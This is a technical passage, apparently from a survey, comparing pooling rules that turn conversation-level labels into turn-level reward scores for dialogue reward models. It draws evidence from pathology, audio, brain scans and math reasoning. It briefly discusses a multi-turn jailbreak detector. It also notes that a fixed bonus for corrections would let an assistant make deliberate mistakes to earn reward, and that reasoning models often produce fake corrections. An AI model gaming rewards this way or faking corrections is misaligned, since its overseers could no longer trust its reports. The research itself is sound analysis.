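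Hense and colleagues also ran the comparison on microscope slides, deleting first the patches that each method ranked most important. They averaged the model's remaining confidence over the deletions, so lower scores are better. For detecting tumours, deleting by attention weight scored 0.65, deleting at random 0.94 and the backward method 0.51. For detecting a viral infection, which has subtler signs, the scores were 0.94, 0.97 and 0.71. Attention weights were therefore informative for tumours but barely better than random deletion for the infection.

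A developer with a trained attention model could use the backward method to get signed turn scores without retraining. However, the method explains what the model relied on, even if the model was wrong to rely on it. If the model had learned to treat role-play openings as harmful, an accurate explanation would attribute the harm to those openings.

### Better labels, worse instances

Baručić and Kybic measured both bag and instance accuracy as they varied the witness rate, the share of a positive bag's instances that are themselves positive, by removing negative instances from positive bags. As the witness rate rose, attention pooling and additive pooling classified bags more accurately and instances less accurately. When nearly every instance in a positive bag is a witness, a model can label the bag correctly by recognising only the most obvious ones. In a companion app where harmful replies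 are common, a developer might see accuracy on conversation labels improve while the turn scores get worse.

Their remedy adds a second loss that applies the bag classifier to single instances. Every instance in a negative bag is labeled negative, which removes the escape route described above. Each instance in a positive bag gets a provisional label equal to its attention weight divided by the largest weight in the bag. On the Camelyon16 cancer slides, this raised patch AUROC from 88.8 to 92.3 (out of 100) and left slide AUROC at about 88. Additive pooling reached only 77.9 for patches, and training on patch labels reached 94.7. The provisional labels still depend on the attention weights, so the remedy is safest for negative bags, where the standard assumption implies that every instance label is correct.

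There is also a theoretical result against attention. *Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?* (Jang and Kwon, 2024) defines learnability separately for bags and for instances, using the "probably approximately correct" framework. In that framework, a method can learn a task if enough data makes its error as small as one likes, with as high a probability as one likes. Jia and colleagues cite the paper as showing that attention-based pooling does not meet this standard, so it has no general guarantee, even with unlimited data. Attention can still do quite well on some datasets, as the results on tumour patches show.

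### Five rules compared on audio

*A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions* (Wang, Li and Metze, October 2018) is the broadest test of how well these rules locate instances. Wang, Li and Metze reused the vehicle and warning sounds from their test of noisy-OR. They trained the same small network with each rule, again without labels for when the sounds occurred, and tested how well it found the right one-second segments in 488 recordings. Their "exponential softmax" is temperature softmax at temperature 1, and their attention rule is the conjunctive kind.

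| Rule | F1, naming sounds | Precision, locating | Recall, locating | F1, locating | Error rate, locating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 45.3 | 49.0 | 27.7 | 35.4 | 84.7% |
| Mean | 50.0 | 36.0 | 48.5 | 41.3 | 105.9% |
| Linear softmax | 49.5 | 45.6 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 84.3% |
| Softmax, temperature 1 | 48.5 | 38.2 | 48.6 | 42.8 | 100.6% |
| Attention | 49.2 | 36.8 | 44.2 | 40.1 | 102.5% |

Precision is the share of flagged segments that contained the sound, and recall is the share of true segments that the network found. The error rate can exceed 100% because it counts false alarms as well as misses.

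The errors match the gradients. Max pooling trains on one frame per recording, so it missed 72% of the segments but raised few false alarms. Mean pooling and temperature 1 raise every frame's score in a positive recording, and both found more segments but raised many false alarms. Linear softmax best balanced misses and false alarms. The four rules other than max pooling were within 1.5 points of one another at naming sounds, so evaluation against the recording labels could hardly have revealed these differences.

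Attention pooling produced the error expected from its gradient. In a recording with speech and bicycle noise but no bus, the network placed most of its weight around the eighth second, where the bus score was low. It correctly predicted no bus for the recording as a whole, but the frames between the fourth and sixth seconds kept high bus scores. Wang and colleagues say that such false positives were common throughout the data.

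Part of the gap between the rules may come from the cut-offs, which were chosen to work best for naming sounds in whole recordings and then applied to one-second segments. A rule whose segment scores are on a different scale from its recording scores would do badly on segments even if it ranked them well. This difference in scale would matter less for reinforcement learning that compares turns with one another.

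The differences also shrank with more data. When Wang and colleagues trained a larger network on two million recordings, max pooling had an F1 of 42.2 for locating sounds, while the other methods ranged from 45.4 to 46.8, with plain averaging the highest. Linear softmax still had the lowest error rate, at 78.9%, compared with 92.0% for attention and 101.8% for averaging.

A follow-up made the weighting adjustable. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Power pooling*, weight each frame by its score raised to a power $m$ that training chooses separately for each kind of sound:

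$$\hat y=\frac{\sum_t b_t\,b_t^{\,m}}{\sum_t b_t^{\,m}} .$$

At $m=0$ this is the mean, at $m=1$ it is linear softmax, and it approaches the maximum as $m$ grows. In a positive recording, training raises scores that are above $\frac{m}{m+1}\hat y$ and lowers scores that are below it.

Power pooling located sounds more accurately than ten alternatives on two datasets. On the vehicle and warning sounds, its F1 for one-second segments was 0.480, compared with 0.471 for linear softmax and 0.434 for attention. On the shorter household sounds, power pooling scored 0.624, linear softmax 0.583 and attention 0.600. Attention beat linear softmax there, so the 2018 ranking of linear softmax above attention is not a general rule.

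The learned powers tended to be small for long sounds, such as a vacuum cleaner ($m=0.337$), and large for short ones. A dialogue model with one power per type of harm might similarly learn a pooling rule close to the mean for flattery that runs through a whole conversation, and one close to the maximum for the disclosure of a home address. Nobody appears to have tried this.

### Brain scans and a jailbreak detector

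More recent results suggest that learned attention often adds little. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of Multiple Instance Learning for 3D Neuroimage Classification* (Harvey, Loevlie et al., 2026) treats each brain scan as a bag of two-dimensional slices. Mean pooling matched or beat more elaborate methods on four of six tasks with moderate amounts of data. For Alzheimer's disease in one dataset, for example, mean pooling had an AUROC of 0.689, compared with 0.673 for attention and 0.614 for max pooling. Many of the gaps between methods are within the variation between repeated runs.

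Mean pooling did worse on the other two tasks. One was finding small, old strokes, which can be less than a centimetre across. Max pooling scored 0.648 on this task and mean pooling 0.610. Harvey and colleagues tentatively suggest that averaging dilutes signs confined to a small region, whereas the signs of Alzheimer's disease are spread over many slices. One harmful reply differs from a generally poor conversation in the same way. On a larger set of 10,000 scans, however, mean pooling slightly outperformed max pooling at finding strokes too, scoring 0.666 against 0.644.

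They also had labels for single slices in 21,744 scans, some of which showed bleeding, so they could check whether attention picked out the slices with blood. Their baseline was a fixed bell curve centred on the middle slice, regardless of what the image showed. It ranked the slices with an AUROC of 0.850, compared with 0.736 for ordinary attention and 0.831 for the best of three attention methods. That best method was marginally ahead of the bell curve on a second measure (0.713 against 0.710) but far behind on a third.

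Dialogue models need the same kind of baseline, such as a rule that always selects the second-to-last reply. If harmful replies usually come near the end of a conversation, this rule may locate them fairly well, and attention weights that do no better have learned little about content.

The closest example from dialogue is a jailbreak detector, which looks for attempts to talk a model into breaking its rules. The detector in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) encodes each turn separately, then uses a second network to compare the turns. Attention pooling over the turns then contributes to a summary of the conversation. On 14,038 conversations, the detector had a precision of 95.9% and a recall of 92.1%. Its F1 was 0.939, 0.07 higher than Claude Opus 4.7's, the best of the other systems tested.

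The detector has a second output that scores each turn, intended for a multiple-instance loss. Hu and colleagues set the weight of that loss to zero, so the output had no effect on training and its scores are meaningless. The experiment shows that a very good conversation classifier can include attention over turns, but it provides no evidence about turn scores.

Switching the loss on would not by itself make the scores suitable as rewards. The second network reads the conversation in both directions, so its output for turn 3 also reflects turns 4 to 24. A refusal could get a high badness score because the assistant gave in later. Hu and colleagues also describe running the detector on each prefix of the conversation. This avoids the problem, but it measures how risky the conversation has become so far, not what the latest turn added.

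Hu and colleagues report that replacing the second network with mean pooling made detection significantly worse. This compares reading turns together with reading them separately and averaging, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the attention weights.

### Softmax weighting on reasoning steps

Jia and colleagues made the most thorough recent case for softmax weighting in June 2026. They adopted temperature softmax after max pooling collapsed onto the last prefix of their worked mathematics solutions. They expect attention to be prone to the same failure because it can put all its weight on that prefix.

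The earlier example of a five-step solution with its first mistake in step 3 shows why softmax weighting might help. The table gives the loss, calculated from the pooling formula, for three possible sets of scores.

| Prefix scores | Maximum | Temperature 0.2 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 (collapsed) | 0 | 0.027 | 0.905 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 (correct) | 0 | 0.004 | 0.219 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 (everything flagged) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

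Unlike the maximum, softmax weighting gives the correct scores a lower loss than the collapsed ones, and a higher temperature widens the gap. But a higher temperature also strengthens the training signal to flag the two correct prefixes at the start. Only correct solutions counteract this signal, because those flags would be false alarms in them.

Jia and colleagues prove that at a low enough temperature, the second effect loses. The expected loss then has a single minimum, at which every positive instance scores 1 and every negative instance scores 0, apart from instances that essentially never occur. The proof has two steps:

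1. Raising a positive instance's score to 1 always raises the pooled score of every bag that contains it. All those bags are positive, so the loss falls.
2. Once the positive instances score 1, lowering a negative instance's score to 0 costs very little in positive bags, because the witness already explains the label. In negative bags it removes a false alarm, and the lower the temperature, the more a confident false alarm costs.

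The second step fails if a negative instance hardly ever occurs in negative bags, which is why Jia and colleagues need their bound, here called $M$, on the ratio of its frequencies in positive and negative bags. The theorem also needs the standard assumption to hold exactly and bags to contain at most $N$ instances. The proof works for any temperature that satisfies

$$\alpha<\frac{1}{2(u+1)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad -\ln\bigl(\alpha(2u+1)\bigr)+M\ln(1-\alpha u)>0,$$

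where $u$ is the solution of $ue^u=(N-1)/e$.

If $M=1$, these inequalities are satisfied when the temperature is below 0.29 for conversations of up to five turns and below 0.14 for conversations of up to forty. If some harmless turns, such as role-play openings, occur ten times as often in harmful conversations as in harmless ones, the limits fall to about 0.14 and 0.06. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a higher temperature may still work.

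The theorem describes the best possible scorer given unlimited data. As Jia and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that training will find that scorer, and they change the training procedure to make this more likely. The full gradient of the pooled score is

$$\frac{\partial\hat y}{\partial b_t}=w_t+\frac{w_t}{\alpha}\,(b_t-\hat y).$$

The second term strengthens the correction for turns that already score above the pooled value and weakens or reverses it for the others. For example, a harmful conversation might have two turns, a role-play opening that has wrongly reached 0.80 and a harmful reply at 0.50. At a temperature of 0.2, the full slopes are 1.04 and −0.04, so training lowers the harmful reply's score. Jia and colleagues drop the second term by treating the weights as constants during the backward pass (a stop-gradient). This changes the slopes to 0.82 and 0.18, so both scores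 rise. In a controlled comparison, the stop-gradient raised the average F1 for finding errors from 62.5 to 64.3.

### Results on locating errors

For the main experiments, Jia and colleagues trained on the same solutions as in their max-pooling experiment and tested on ProcessBench, a set of about 3,400 solutions in which people marked the first error. A model gets credit for a flawed solution only if it identifies the first wrong step, and for a correct solution only if it flags no steps. The F1 score combines these two success rates.

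| Training method | Llama, 3 billion parameters | Qwen, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax weighting | 37.6 | 40.2 |
| PQM, which ranks steps around an estimated first error | 30.2 | 38.1 |
| ImplicitPRM, whose step scores add up to the solution's score | 30.9 | 32.5 |
| MathShepherd, which labels steps by sampling continuations | 21.8 | 27.8 |

Softmax weighting had the highest average with both models, and unlike PQM and MathShepherd, it needs no sampled continuations. Of these comparisons, the one with ImplicitPRM is closest to a test of softmax weighting against a sum, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

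The scores are still low in absolute terms. On the hardest quarter or so of the benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter model found the first error in only 11.3% of flawed solutions, and PQM had a higher F1 there. The model was more useful for choosing among complete solutions. Averaged over three solution-writing models and three sample sizes, it chose correctly 55.2% of the time, compared with 54.2% for the next-best method and 50.2% for a majority vote.

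Final answers are also imperfect labels, because a flawed solution can reach the right answer. To compare pooling rules without this problem, Jia and colleagues took 30,000 solutions in which people had marked the first error and kept only whether each solution contained an error. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each rule. Softmax weighting at temperature 0.2 did best, ahead of averaging the scores, averaging the embeddings, attention and conjunctive pooling. It performed almost as well as a model trained on the step labels.

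This is the most direct comparison of pooling rules on language, and it favours softmax weighting, but there are two reasons for caution. First, softmax weighting was tried at several temperatures on the same benchmark used for the comparison, while the other rules had no such setting to adjust. Second, the paper's formula for conjunctive pooling divides by the number of instances even though the weights already add up to 1. If the code did the same, a five-step solution could never score above 0.2, which would have put that rule at a severe disadvantage.

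Jia and colleagues also tested the effect of mislabelled solutions, which matters for harm labels because reviewers sometimes overlook a harmful reply. When they replaced up to 20% of the correct solutions with flawed ones still labelled correct, the average F1 fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. Real oversights may do more damage, since reviewers probably miss the same subtle kinds of harm repeatedly.

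### The temperature needs labelled steps

Jia and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 in their main experiments, after trying twenty values between 0.1 and 2.0. This is outside the range that the theorem covers, which is always below 0.5. The best temperature was 0.2 in the comparison of pooling rules and 0.03 in a test on reasoning about 14 subjects, including law and psychology. In that test, the method reached an F1 of 46.0, compared with 49.5 for training on step labels.

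No single temperature was best, even within one experiment. Higher temperatures made the model worse at finding errors in solutions to grade-school problems but better on competition problems. Jia and colleagues explain that flawed solutions to hard problems contain more errors, so spreading the correction over many steps does less harm.

If a dialogue model scores each reply on its own conduct, a temperature that works well for mathematics could be too high, particularly in long conversations, and push harmless replies toward "harmful". A wrong mathematical solution often has several positive prefixes, whereas a harmful conversation may have only one positive reply.

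Choosing the temperature requires instance labels. Jia and colleagues chose 1.0 using 1,000 solutions in which people had marked the errors, and they explain that held-out solutions with only outcome labels would not have worked. To do the same for a dialogue reward model, a team would have to pay reviewers to mark the harmful turns in some conversations. A thousand conversations is a small fraction of what training on turn labels would require, but a team with only conversation labels cannot tune the temperature this way.

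## Order, context and repair between turns

Max, mean and noisy-OR pooling all ignore the order of the turns. For any reordering $\pi$ of fixed turn scores,

$$g(s_{\pi(1)},\dots,s_{\pi(n)})=g(s_1,\dots,s_n),$$

because a maximum, a sum and a product come out the same in any order. Softmax weighting ignores order too, since its weights follow from the scores.

In Conversation B, the coding session, swapping the poor third reply with the last one leaves the minimum at 0.30, the mean at 0.74 and the product at 0.156, but the user could easily rate the new version lower. In the original, two good suggestions follow the poor one and may fix what it broke. After the swap, she closes the chat with broken code. (Any tendency to give endings extra weight would widen the gap.)

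A model can represent order in the pooling rule, by weighting turns by position. It can also do so in the scorer, by giving the scorer the earlier turns as input, so that the same reply can get different scores at different points in the dialogue.

*A Role-Selected Sharing Network for Joint Machine-Human Chatting Handoff* uses a scorer that reads earlier turns. It also includes one of the few comparisons of pooling rules on real dialogue turns. The instances are customers' messages to a shop's service chat, and each conversation's label is the customer's rating on a three-grade scale. The table shows how often each rule predicted the right grade.

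| Rule for combining message scores | Clothes | Make-up |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 61.2% | 42.1% |
| Average | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Last customer message only | 75.6% | 76.8% |
| Learned attention | 79.5% | 80.8% |

The last message's score alone predicted conversation labels more accurately than the average score of all messages, but this is limited evidence that endings are important. The lead was about 19 dialogues in a test set of about 1,000 and 11 in a test set of 354. The scorer also compares each message with all earlier ones, so the last message's score can reflect the whole conversation. Finally, the comparison measures only accuracy on conversation labels, so it provides little information about the turn scores.

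### Three meanings of a turn score

What a turn score means depends on what the developer treats as an instance. Suppose a user names a painkiller and asks how much to take. The assistant answers "Two tablets every four hours", which is twice the safe dose of that drug, and later says "You're welcome". The correct badness scores are:

| Instance | Question the score answers | "Two tablets every four hours" | "You're welcome" |
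|---|---|---|---|
| Turn alone | Is this text harmful by itself? | 0 | 0 |
| Turn with its history | Should the assistant have given this reply here? | 1 | 0 |
| Prefix | Does the conversation so far contain an error? | 1 | 1 |

A scorer given only the turn can't recognise the overdose, because the drug's name is in the user's message. *Using Customer Service Dialogues for Satisfaction Analysis with Context-Assisted Multiple Instance Learning* (Song et al., 2019) addresses this kind of problem by adding matched clues from the context to the representation of each customer message.

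Jia and colleagues chose prefixes for mathematics because steps after an error inherit it, which leaves their individual correctness ill-defined.

The second and third definitions give the scorer the same input: everything up to and including the turn. Only training can determine which one the scorer learns, and conversation labels are a poor signal for this. For these two replies, the patterns 1, 0 and 1, 1 both pool to 1 under max and noisy-OR, so the loss is the same. Mean pooling gives 0.5 and 1, so training on a harmful label favours 1, 1, the prefix pattern. A developer who wants to know whether each reply was acceptable may therefore get a model that penalises every reply after the first mistake.

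All the blame can also be assigned to a later turn, as when max pooling collapses onto the last prefix. In one of the make-up dialogues, a customer asks for a product for dull skin, the chatbot tells her to order something and return it if it doesn't suit her, and she complains twice. The chatbot's reply caused the dissatisfaction, but her complaints reveal it much more plainly. If the instances were the chatbot's replies, the next reply would have both complaints in its history, so a model could easily score it as bad even if it were a good apology. Credit can shift in the same way to an unremarkable reply whose history includes a user's thanks.

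Averaging prefix scores makes the result depend on order again. If every prefix containing an error scores 1 and the others score 0, an error in the first of five replies gives a mean of 1.0 and an error in the last gives 0.2. The early error therefore counts five times as much, though a user left with broken code might think the late one was worse.

### Differences between successive prefixes

Instead of pooling prefix scores, one can reward each turn for how much it changed them:

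$$r_t=V(x_1,\dots,x_t)-V(x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $V$ scores the conversation so far. If the prefixes of Conversation A have badness 0.05, 0.10, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.80, the third reply is charged 0.70 and the two after it nothing. This removes the repeated penalty.

*Broaden Your Scope! Efficient Multi-Turn Conversation Planning for LLMs Using Semantic Space* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) uses such differences to choose an assistant's replies by planning several turns ahead. The method was tested with two measures of a conversation: the total length of the user's replies and a harmfulness score from the classifier Llama Guard 2. Both measures make sense for an unfinished conversation, so the difference between two prefixes does too. With up to three seconds of planning, the method achieved higher total rewards over five turns than picking the reply with the best immediate reward. A language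 model played the user, and the experiment didn't check the rewards of individual turns.

In Chen and colleagues' method, each prefix ends with the user's message, so the reward for a reply includes the user's reaction. Suppose the user with the painkiller takes the tablets, reports feeling dizzy, and then gets a correction and a phone number to call. The scores below are invented predictions of her final rating.

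| Point in the conversation | Predicted quality |
|---|---|
| Before the advice | 0.6 |
| Assistant gives the wrong dose | 0.5 |
| User says she took it and feels dizzy | 0.1 |
| Assistant corrects the dose and gives a number to call | 0.4 |
| User says she is calling | 0.5 |

If prefixes end with the user's messages, the reply with the wrong dose gets −0.5 and the correction gets +0.4. If they end with the assistant's replies, both get −0.1, because the correction's score includes the drop from the bad news just before it. Ending with the user's messages is clearly better here, but it helps only when the user reacts promptly. If she reports the dizziness eight turns later, the reply just before her report gets the drop.

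Prefix differences make more sense than pooling when the label describes a state that the conversation can reach or lose, such as "the problem is solved", and the developer has a scorer that works on unfinished conversations. If all the labels are for finished conversations, training does not ensure that the scores of short prefixes are correct.

### Five tasks with a hidden state

The experiments by Early and colleagues show how badly this can go wrong. In their five simulated tasks, the reward for a step depends on something that the current state doesn't show:

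- **Timer:** a treasure zone costs a point per step for the first 50 steps and earns a point per step afterwards.
- **Moving:** the treasure zone moves left and right.
- **Key:** the treasure is worth nothing until the agent has picked up a key.
- **Charger:** the treasure is worth more the longer the agent has spent in a charging zone.
- **Lunar Lander:** a spacecraft has to stay on a landing pad for 50 steps, then take off and hover.

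Early and colleagues compared four designs, each trained only on returns, the totals of true rewards computed by a program. A memoryless network scores each step alone and adds up the scores. The other three use an LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that carries a memory vector from step to step. The *return-only* LSTM predicts just the total, and its step rewards are the differences between successive partial predictions. The *summed* LSTM predicts a reward at each step and adds up the rewards. The last design also sums step rewards, but gives the output layer direct access to the current step, so the memory only has to store the past.

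Each cell gives the mean squared error on returns, then on step rewards. The reward errors for Lunar Lander are on a different scale.

| Model | Timer | Moving | Key | Charger | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 130.8 / 0.217 | 22.24 / 0.068 | 7.764 / 0.011 | 7.783 / 0.025 | 2.297 / 7.484 |
| Return-only LSTM | 3.151 / 101.8 | 13.04 / 3.033 | 0.360 / 0.010 | 0.689 / 0.037 | 0.416 / 120.2 |
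| Summed LSTM | 7.313 / 0.263 | 11.13 / 0.069 | 0.488 / 0.002 | 0.628 / 0.005 | 1.223 / 9.336 |
| Summed LSTM, direct access | 0.605 / 0.073 | 5.307 / 0.026 | 0.391 / 0.001 | 0.125 / 0.001 | 0.501 / 7.365 |

The return-only LSTM predicted returns best of all on Key and Lunar Lander. Yet on Lunar Lander its reward error was 16 times that of the memoryless network, which couldn't represent the task at all. On Timer, its return error was about a fortieth of the memoryless network's and its reward error about 470 times as large. True rewards there are −1, 0 or 1, so predicting zero everywhere would have given an error of at most 1, compared with 101.8. (The standard error was 60, so a few of the ten runs probably account for most of this.)

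Both results can occur together because the differences add up to the final prediction whatever the intermediate predictions are. If a predicted partial return is 10 too high, one reward is 10 too high and the next is 10 too low, so the total doesn't change. Training corrected only the final prediction. Subtraction worked better in a smaller test, with sequences of 10 to 20 steps and a reward that depended on the position of a dial. Its reward error was 0.244, against 0.954 for the memoryless network and 0.022 for the best model. Varied lengths may have helped, because the network was trained on some complete sequences as short as the prefixes of others, but the task was also simpler.

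A developer who trains a reward model on complete conversations and then subtracts prefix scores uses the return-only design. Training on conversations that stop at many points, with a label for each, should reduce the problem.

Early and colleagues also used the learned rewards to train agents. The design with direct access gave the best results, and on Timer and Lunar Lander its agents beat agents trained with the true rewards and hidden states. On Lunar Lander, agents trained with the other two LSTM designs almost never learned to hover. The direct-access design also tolerated wrong labels fairly well. On nearly every measure, it did better than the memoryless network trained on correct returns until Early and colleagues swapped at least 30% of its own returns.

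The Key task shows another problem that remains even with perfect rewards. Picking up the key gets no reward, and all the reward comes later, at the treasure. Similarly, a clarifying question may get no reward while the answer it made possible gets all of it. Reinforcement learning can still credit the question if it adds later rewards to each turn's own, but if it uses only the immediate reward, the assistant has no reason to ask.

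### From synthetic labels to human ones

Early and colleagues list three ways in which real labels would differ from theirs. People find it easier to compare two trajectories than to give an exact return, they can label only a small share of the data, and they make mistakes. Of these three, the experiments covered only labelling mistakes.

Later work has mostly used comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) places Early and colleagues among the few who dropped the assumption that each step's reward is independent of the past. *Preference Transformer* (2023) also drops this assumption, fitting human preferences between trajectory segments with a weighted sum of history-dependent rewards, $\sum_t w_t\hat r_t$. *PrefMoE* (2026) describes a general shift toward models that read whole sequences, because people's preferences often depend on context and consistency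 over time.

Human labels don't remove the ambiguity about individual steps. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sums step rewards over each clip that people compare, and acknowledges that these comparisons don't uniquely identify the step rewards. Its method therefore penalises large rewards and abrupt changes over time, and also learns from the reasons people give for their choices. In dialogue, such reasons could be very useful because they may identify the bad reply. The penalty on abrupt changes would be risky for harm labels, because a single dangerous reply among harmless ones is an abrupt change.

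These studies deal with robots and other controlled agents. It is still an open question whether history-dependent rewards learned from human ratings would match people's judgements of single replies in a conversation.

### When a later turn corrects the error

Repair is the hardest case for any rule that scores a dialogue by its worst turn. If an assistant gives a wrong formula in its second reply and corrects it in its fourth, the user may be fully satisfied.

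Models that score mathematical reasoning have the same difficulty. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) collected solutions with correct final answers, some without errors and others with errors that were later corrected. The table shows how often three existing models judged the solutions correct.

| Model | No errors | Corrected errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
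| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

A model that strictly follows the weakest-link principle should reject every solution in the last column, so the low figures partly reflect the definition these models learned. Yang and colleagues changed the definition so that a step that builds on a mistake is also wrong (*error propagation*), but a step that corrects the mistake or starts a sound new approach is right (*error cessation*). A language model labelled 1.7 million samples by these rules, and a model trained on them reached an F1 of 0.828 for single steps, compared with 0.768 for the best alternative. The test labels came from another language model and human annotators, so part of the gain may come from the training and test labels sharing a definition of error.

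Jia and colleagues' weakest-link method excludes self-correction, but they outline an extension that scores only the reasoning still in force:

1. Represent the reasoning as a graph, with premises and conclusions as nodes and arrows showing what follows from what.
2. When a step retracts something, delete or change the corresponding nodes.
3. Write out what remains as an ordinary chain without backtracking, and estimate the probability that it contains an error.
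4. Compare this probability with the one before the step. If it fell, the step improved the reasoning.

For example, suppose step 2 of a solution calculates 6 × 7 as 41, step 3 uses the result, and step 4 retracts both and writes 42. The error probabilities for steps 1 to 4 might be 0.05, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.10. Step 2 then gets a penalty of 0.85, step 3 gets nothing, and step 4 gets a reward of 0.80. The standard assumption holds again, but only for the nodes that remain after the retraction. This is a proposal that Jia and colleagues have not tested.

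Rewarding the change means that an assistant gains nothing overall by making a mistake on purpose and then fixing it, because the two changes cancel. A fixed bonus for each correction would let it earn extra reward by doing this.

The scorer has to recognise real corrections. *FoE* (2026) distinguishes true corrections from refusals to correct and fake corrections. It finds that the last two outnumber true corrections in the solutions that reasoning models write after their first. *First Try Matters* (2025) finds that such models' reflections mostly confirm an earlier answer. A scorer that learned to reward phrases like "Let me correct that" would often reward replies that correct nothing.

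Repair also makes a conversation's label misleading about the original mistake. If the conversation with the wrong formula gets a "good" label, training with max pooling lowers the badness score of the second reply, even though that reply was wrong. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) addresses a related problem in methods that judge a step by whether continuations from it reach the right answer. Its method uses a language model to check whether a successful continuation explicitly corrected the step, and if so, counts the continuation as a failure for that step. The same idea could work for pooling if developers left corrected replies out of the pool, so that a good label wouldn't count as evidence that those replies were sound.

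### After the user has acted

Deleting retracted content works for private reasoning because only the final answer has consequences, but in a conversation the user reads each reply as it arrives and may act on it before the correction.

In the painkiller conversation, the assistant could correct the dose before the user takes the tablets or after. Once the wrong dose is deleted, the remaining advice may be equally sound in both versions. Adding "she took a double dose" to the graph as a premise doesn't change this, because the premise is true and the assistant can reason from it correctly. The error probability is therefore low in both versions, although the user was harmed in only one.

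The method therefore carries over as a test of whether the assistant's current advice is sound. A label for the whole conversation needs a second term. Let $e_T$ be 1 if any advice still in force at the end is wrong, and $c_T$ be 1 if acting on earlier advice did damage that remains at the end. Then

$$Y=\max(e_T,\,c_T).$$

This formula follows from the meaning of the label. A correction can return $e$ to 0 at any time, but it can return $c$ to 0 only if the damage is reversible. Either way, the original reply should keep its bad turn score, since the assistant couldn't know that a correction would come in time.

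$c_T$ is often missing from the transcript. Users seldom report whether they followed a piece of advice, and someone who came to harm may never return to the chat. A scorer would have to estimate the chance that the user acted before the correction, which depends on how urgent the advice was and how much time passed. Timestamps would help, as would an assistant that asks whether the user has already followed the earlier advice when it corrects itself.

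## Pairwise preferences and tests for choosing a pooling rule

So far, each conversation has had a label of its own, but developers often train reward models on comparisons instead. A person or a language model reads two conversations and picks the better one. The standard way to turn such choices into a training loss, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives, is the Bradley–Terry model. The probability of choosing conversation $C$ over conversation $C'$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

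$$P=\sigma\bigl(R(C)-R(C')\bigr),\qquad L=-\ln P .$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $C$ is the conversation the person chose, and $R$ is the pooled turn score. If the turn scores measure badness, $R$ is the negative of the pooled badness.

### Two conversations that differ only in the last turn

Suppose the two conversations are identical except for the assistant's last reply. If the scorer reads from left to right, each shared turn has the same score $s_t$ in both. The gradient for that score is then

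$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_t}=-(1-P)\left[\frac{\partial R(C)}{\partial s_t}-\frac{\partial R(C')}{\partial s_t}\right].$$

With sum pooling, both slopes in the bracket are equal, so the shared turns cancel. They also cancel with mean pooling, because the conversations have the same length, but the mean divides the difference between the last turns by $n$. If turn scores lie between 0 and 1, the pooled scores of two forty-turn conversations that differ only in the last turn can differ by at most 0.025, so the predicted preference cannot exceed 50.6%. To predict stronger preferences, a developer would have to multiply the mean by a constant or let the turn scores range more widely.

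Max pooling behaves differently. Suppose the conversations share one reply with a badness of 0.6, and their last replies have a badness of 0.8 and 0.1. The person chooses the conversation that ends with the 0.1 reply. Its maximum is 0.6, from the shared reply, and the other conversation's maximum is 0.8. The table gives the gradients for this example under several rules. A positive gradient means training lowers the badness score.

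| Rule | Shared reply (0.6) | Rejected ending (0.8) | Chosen ending (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | −0.33 | +0.33 |
| Mean | 0 | −0.21 | +0.21 |
| Max | +0.45 | −0.45 | 0 |
| Noisy-OR | +0.30 | −0.17 | +0.17 |
| Softmax, temperature 0.2, weights held constant | +0.30 | −0.33 | +0.03 |

Max pooling lowers the shared reply's badness, although the comparison gives no information about that reply. Even if the reply was harmful, training on this pair keeps lowering its score until it is no higher than the chosen ending's. If the shared badness were 0.9 instead, both maxima would be 0.9, the two gradients for the shared reply would cancel, and the endings would get no correction.

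With noisy-OR, the reward can be defined as the logarithm of the probability that the conversation is harmless. This reward is a sum over turns, $\sum_t\ln(1-b_t)$, so the turns that two conversations share cancel exactly in the difference between their rewards.

With learned attention, the shared terms cancel only if the shared turns get the same weights in both conversations. The weights add up to 1, so a different last reply usually changes them. The update to a shared reply's badness score then depends on how much attention the endings get, not on whether the shared reply was harmful. For example, if the shared reply has a weight of 0.5 in the rejected conversation, training raises its badness score when its weight in the chosen conversation is 0.25 and lowers it when that weight is 0.75.

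Cancellation prevents wrong updates, but it also leaves the baseline reward for each prompt undetermined. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to both rewards leaves the preference probabilities unchanged. For pairs that differ only in the last turn, the "prompt" is the whole shared history. The scorer could therefore add 3 to every reply in a medical conversation and subtract 3 from every reply in a conversation about films, and still fit all the comparisons. These shifts do no harm if reinforcement learning compares several replies to the same history, but they matter if the method adds up rewards across turns or compares one turn with another.

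### Adding differences in earlier turns

Such pairs are common. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *MUSIC* that widely used preference datasets consist mostly of single-turn pairs and of longer conversations that differ only in the final turn. People take much longer to compare two long conversations that differ throughout.

Their remedy is to generate pairs that differ over several turns. The method cuts an existing conversation at a random turn and continues it twice from there, with Gemini 1.5 Pro playing both the user and the assistant. In one version, the assistant answers normally. In the other, it first rewrites the user's request as a related but different one, then answers that one well. The rewritten request doesn't appear in the transcript, so the reply reads as a fluent answer to slightly the wrong question. This happens at every new turn, for up to five turns.

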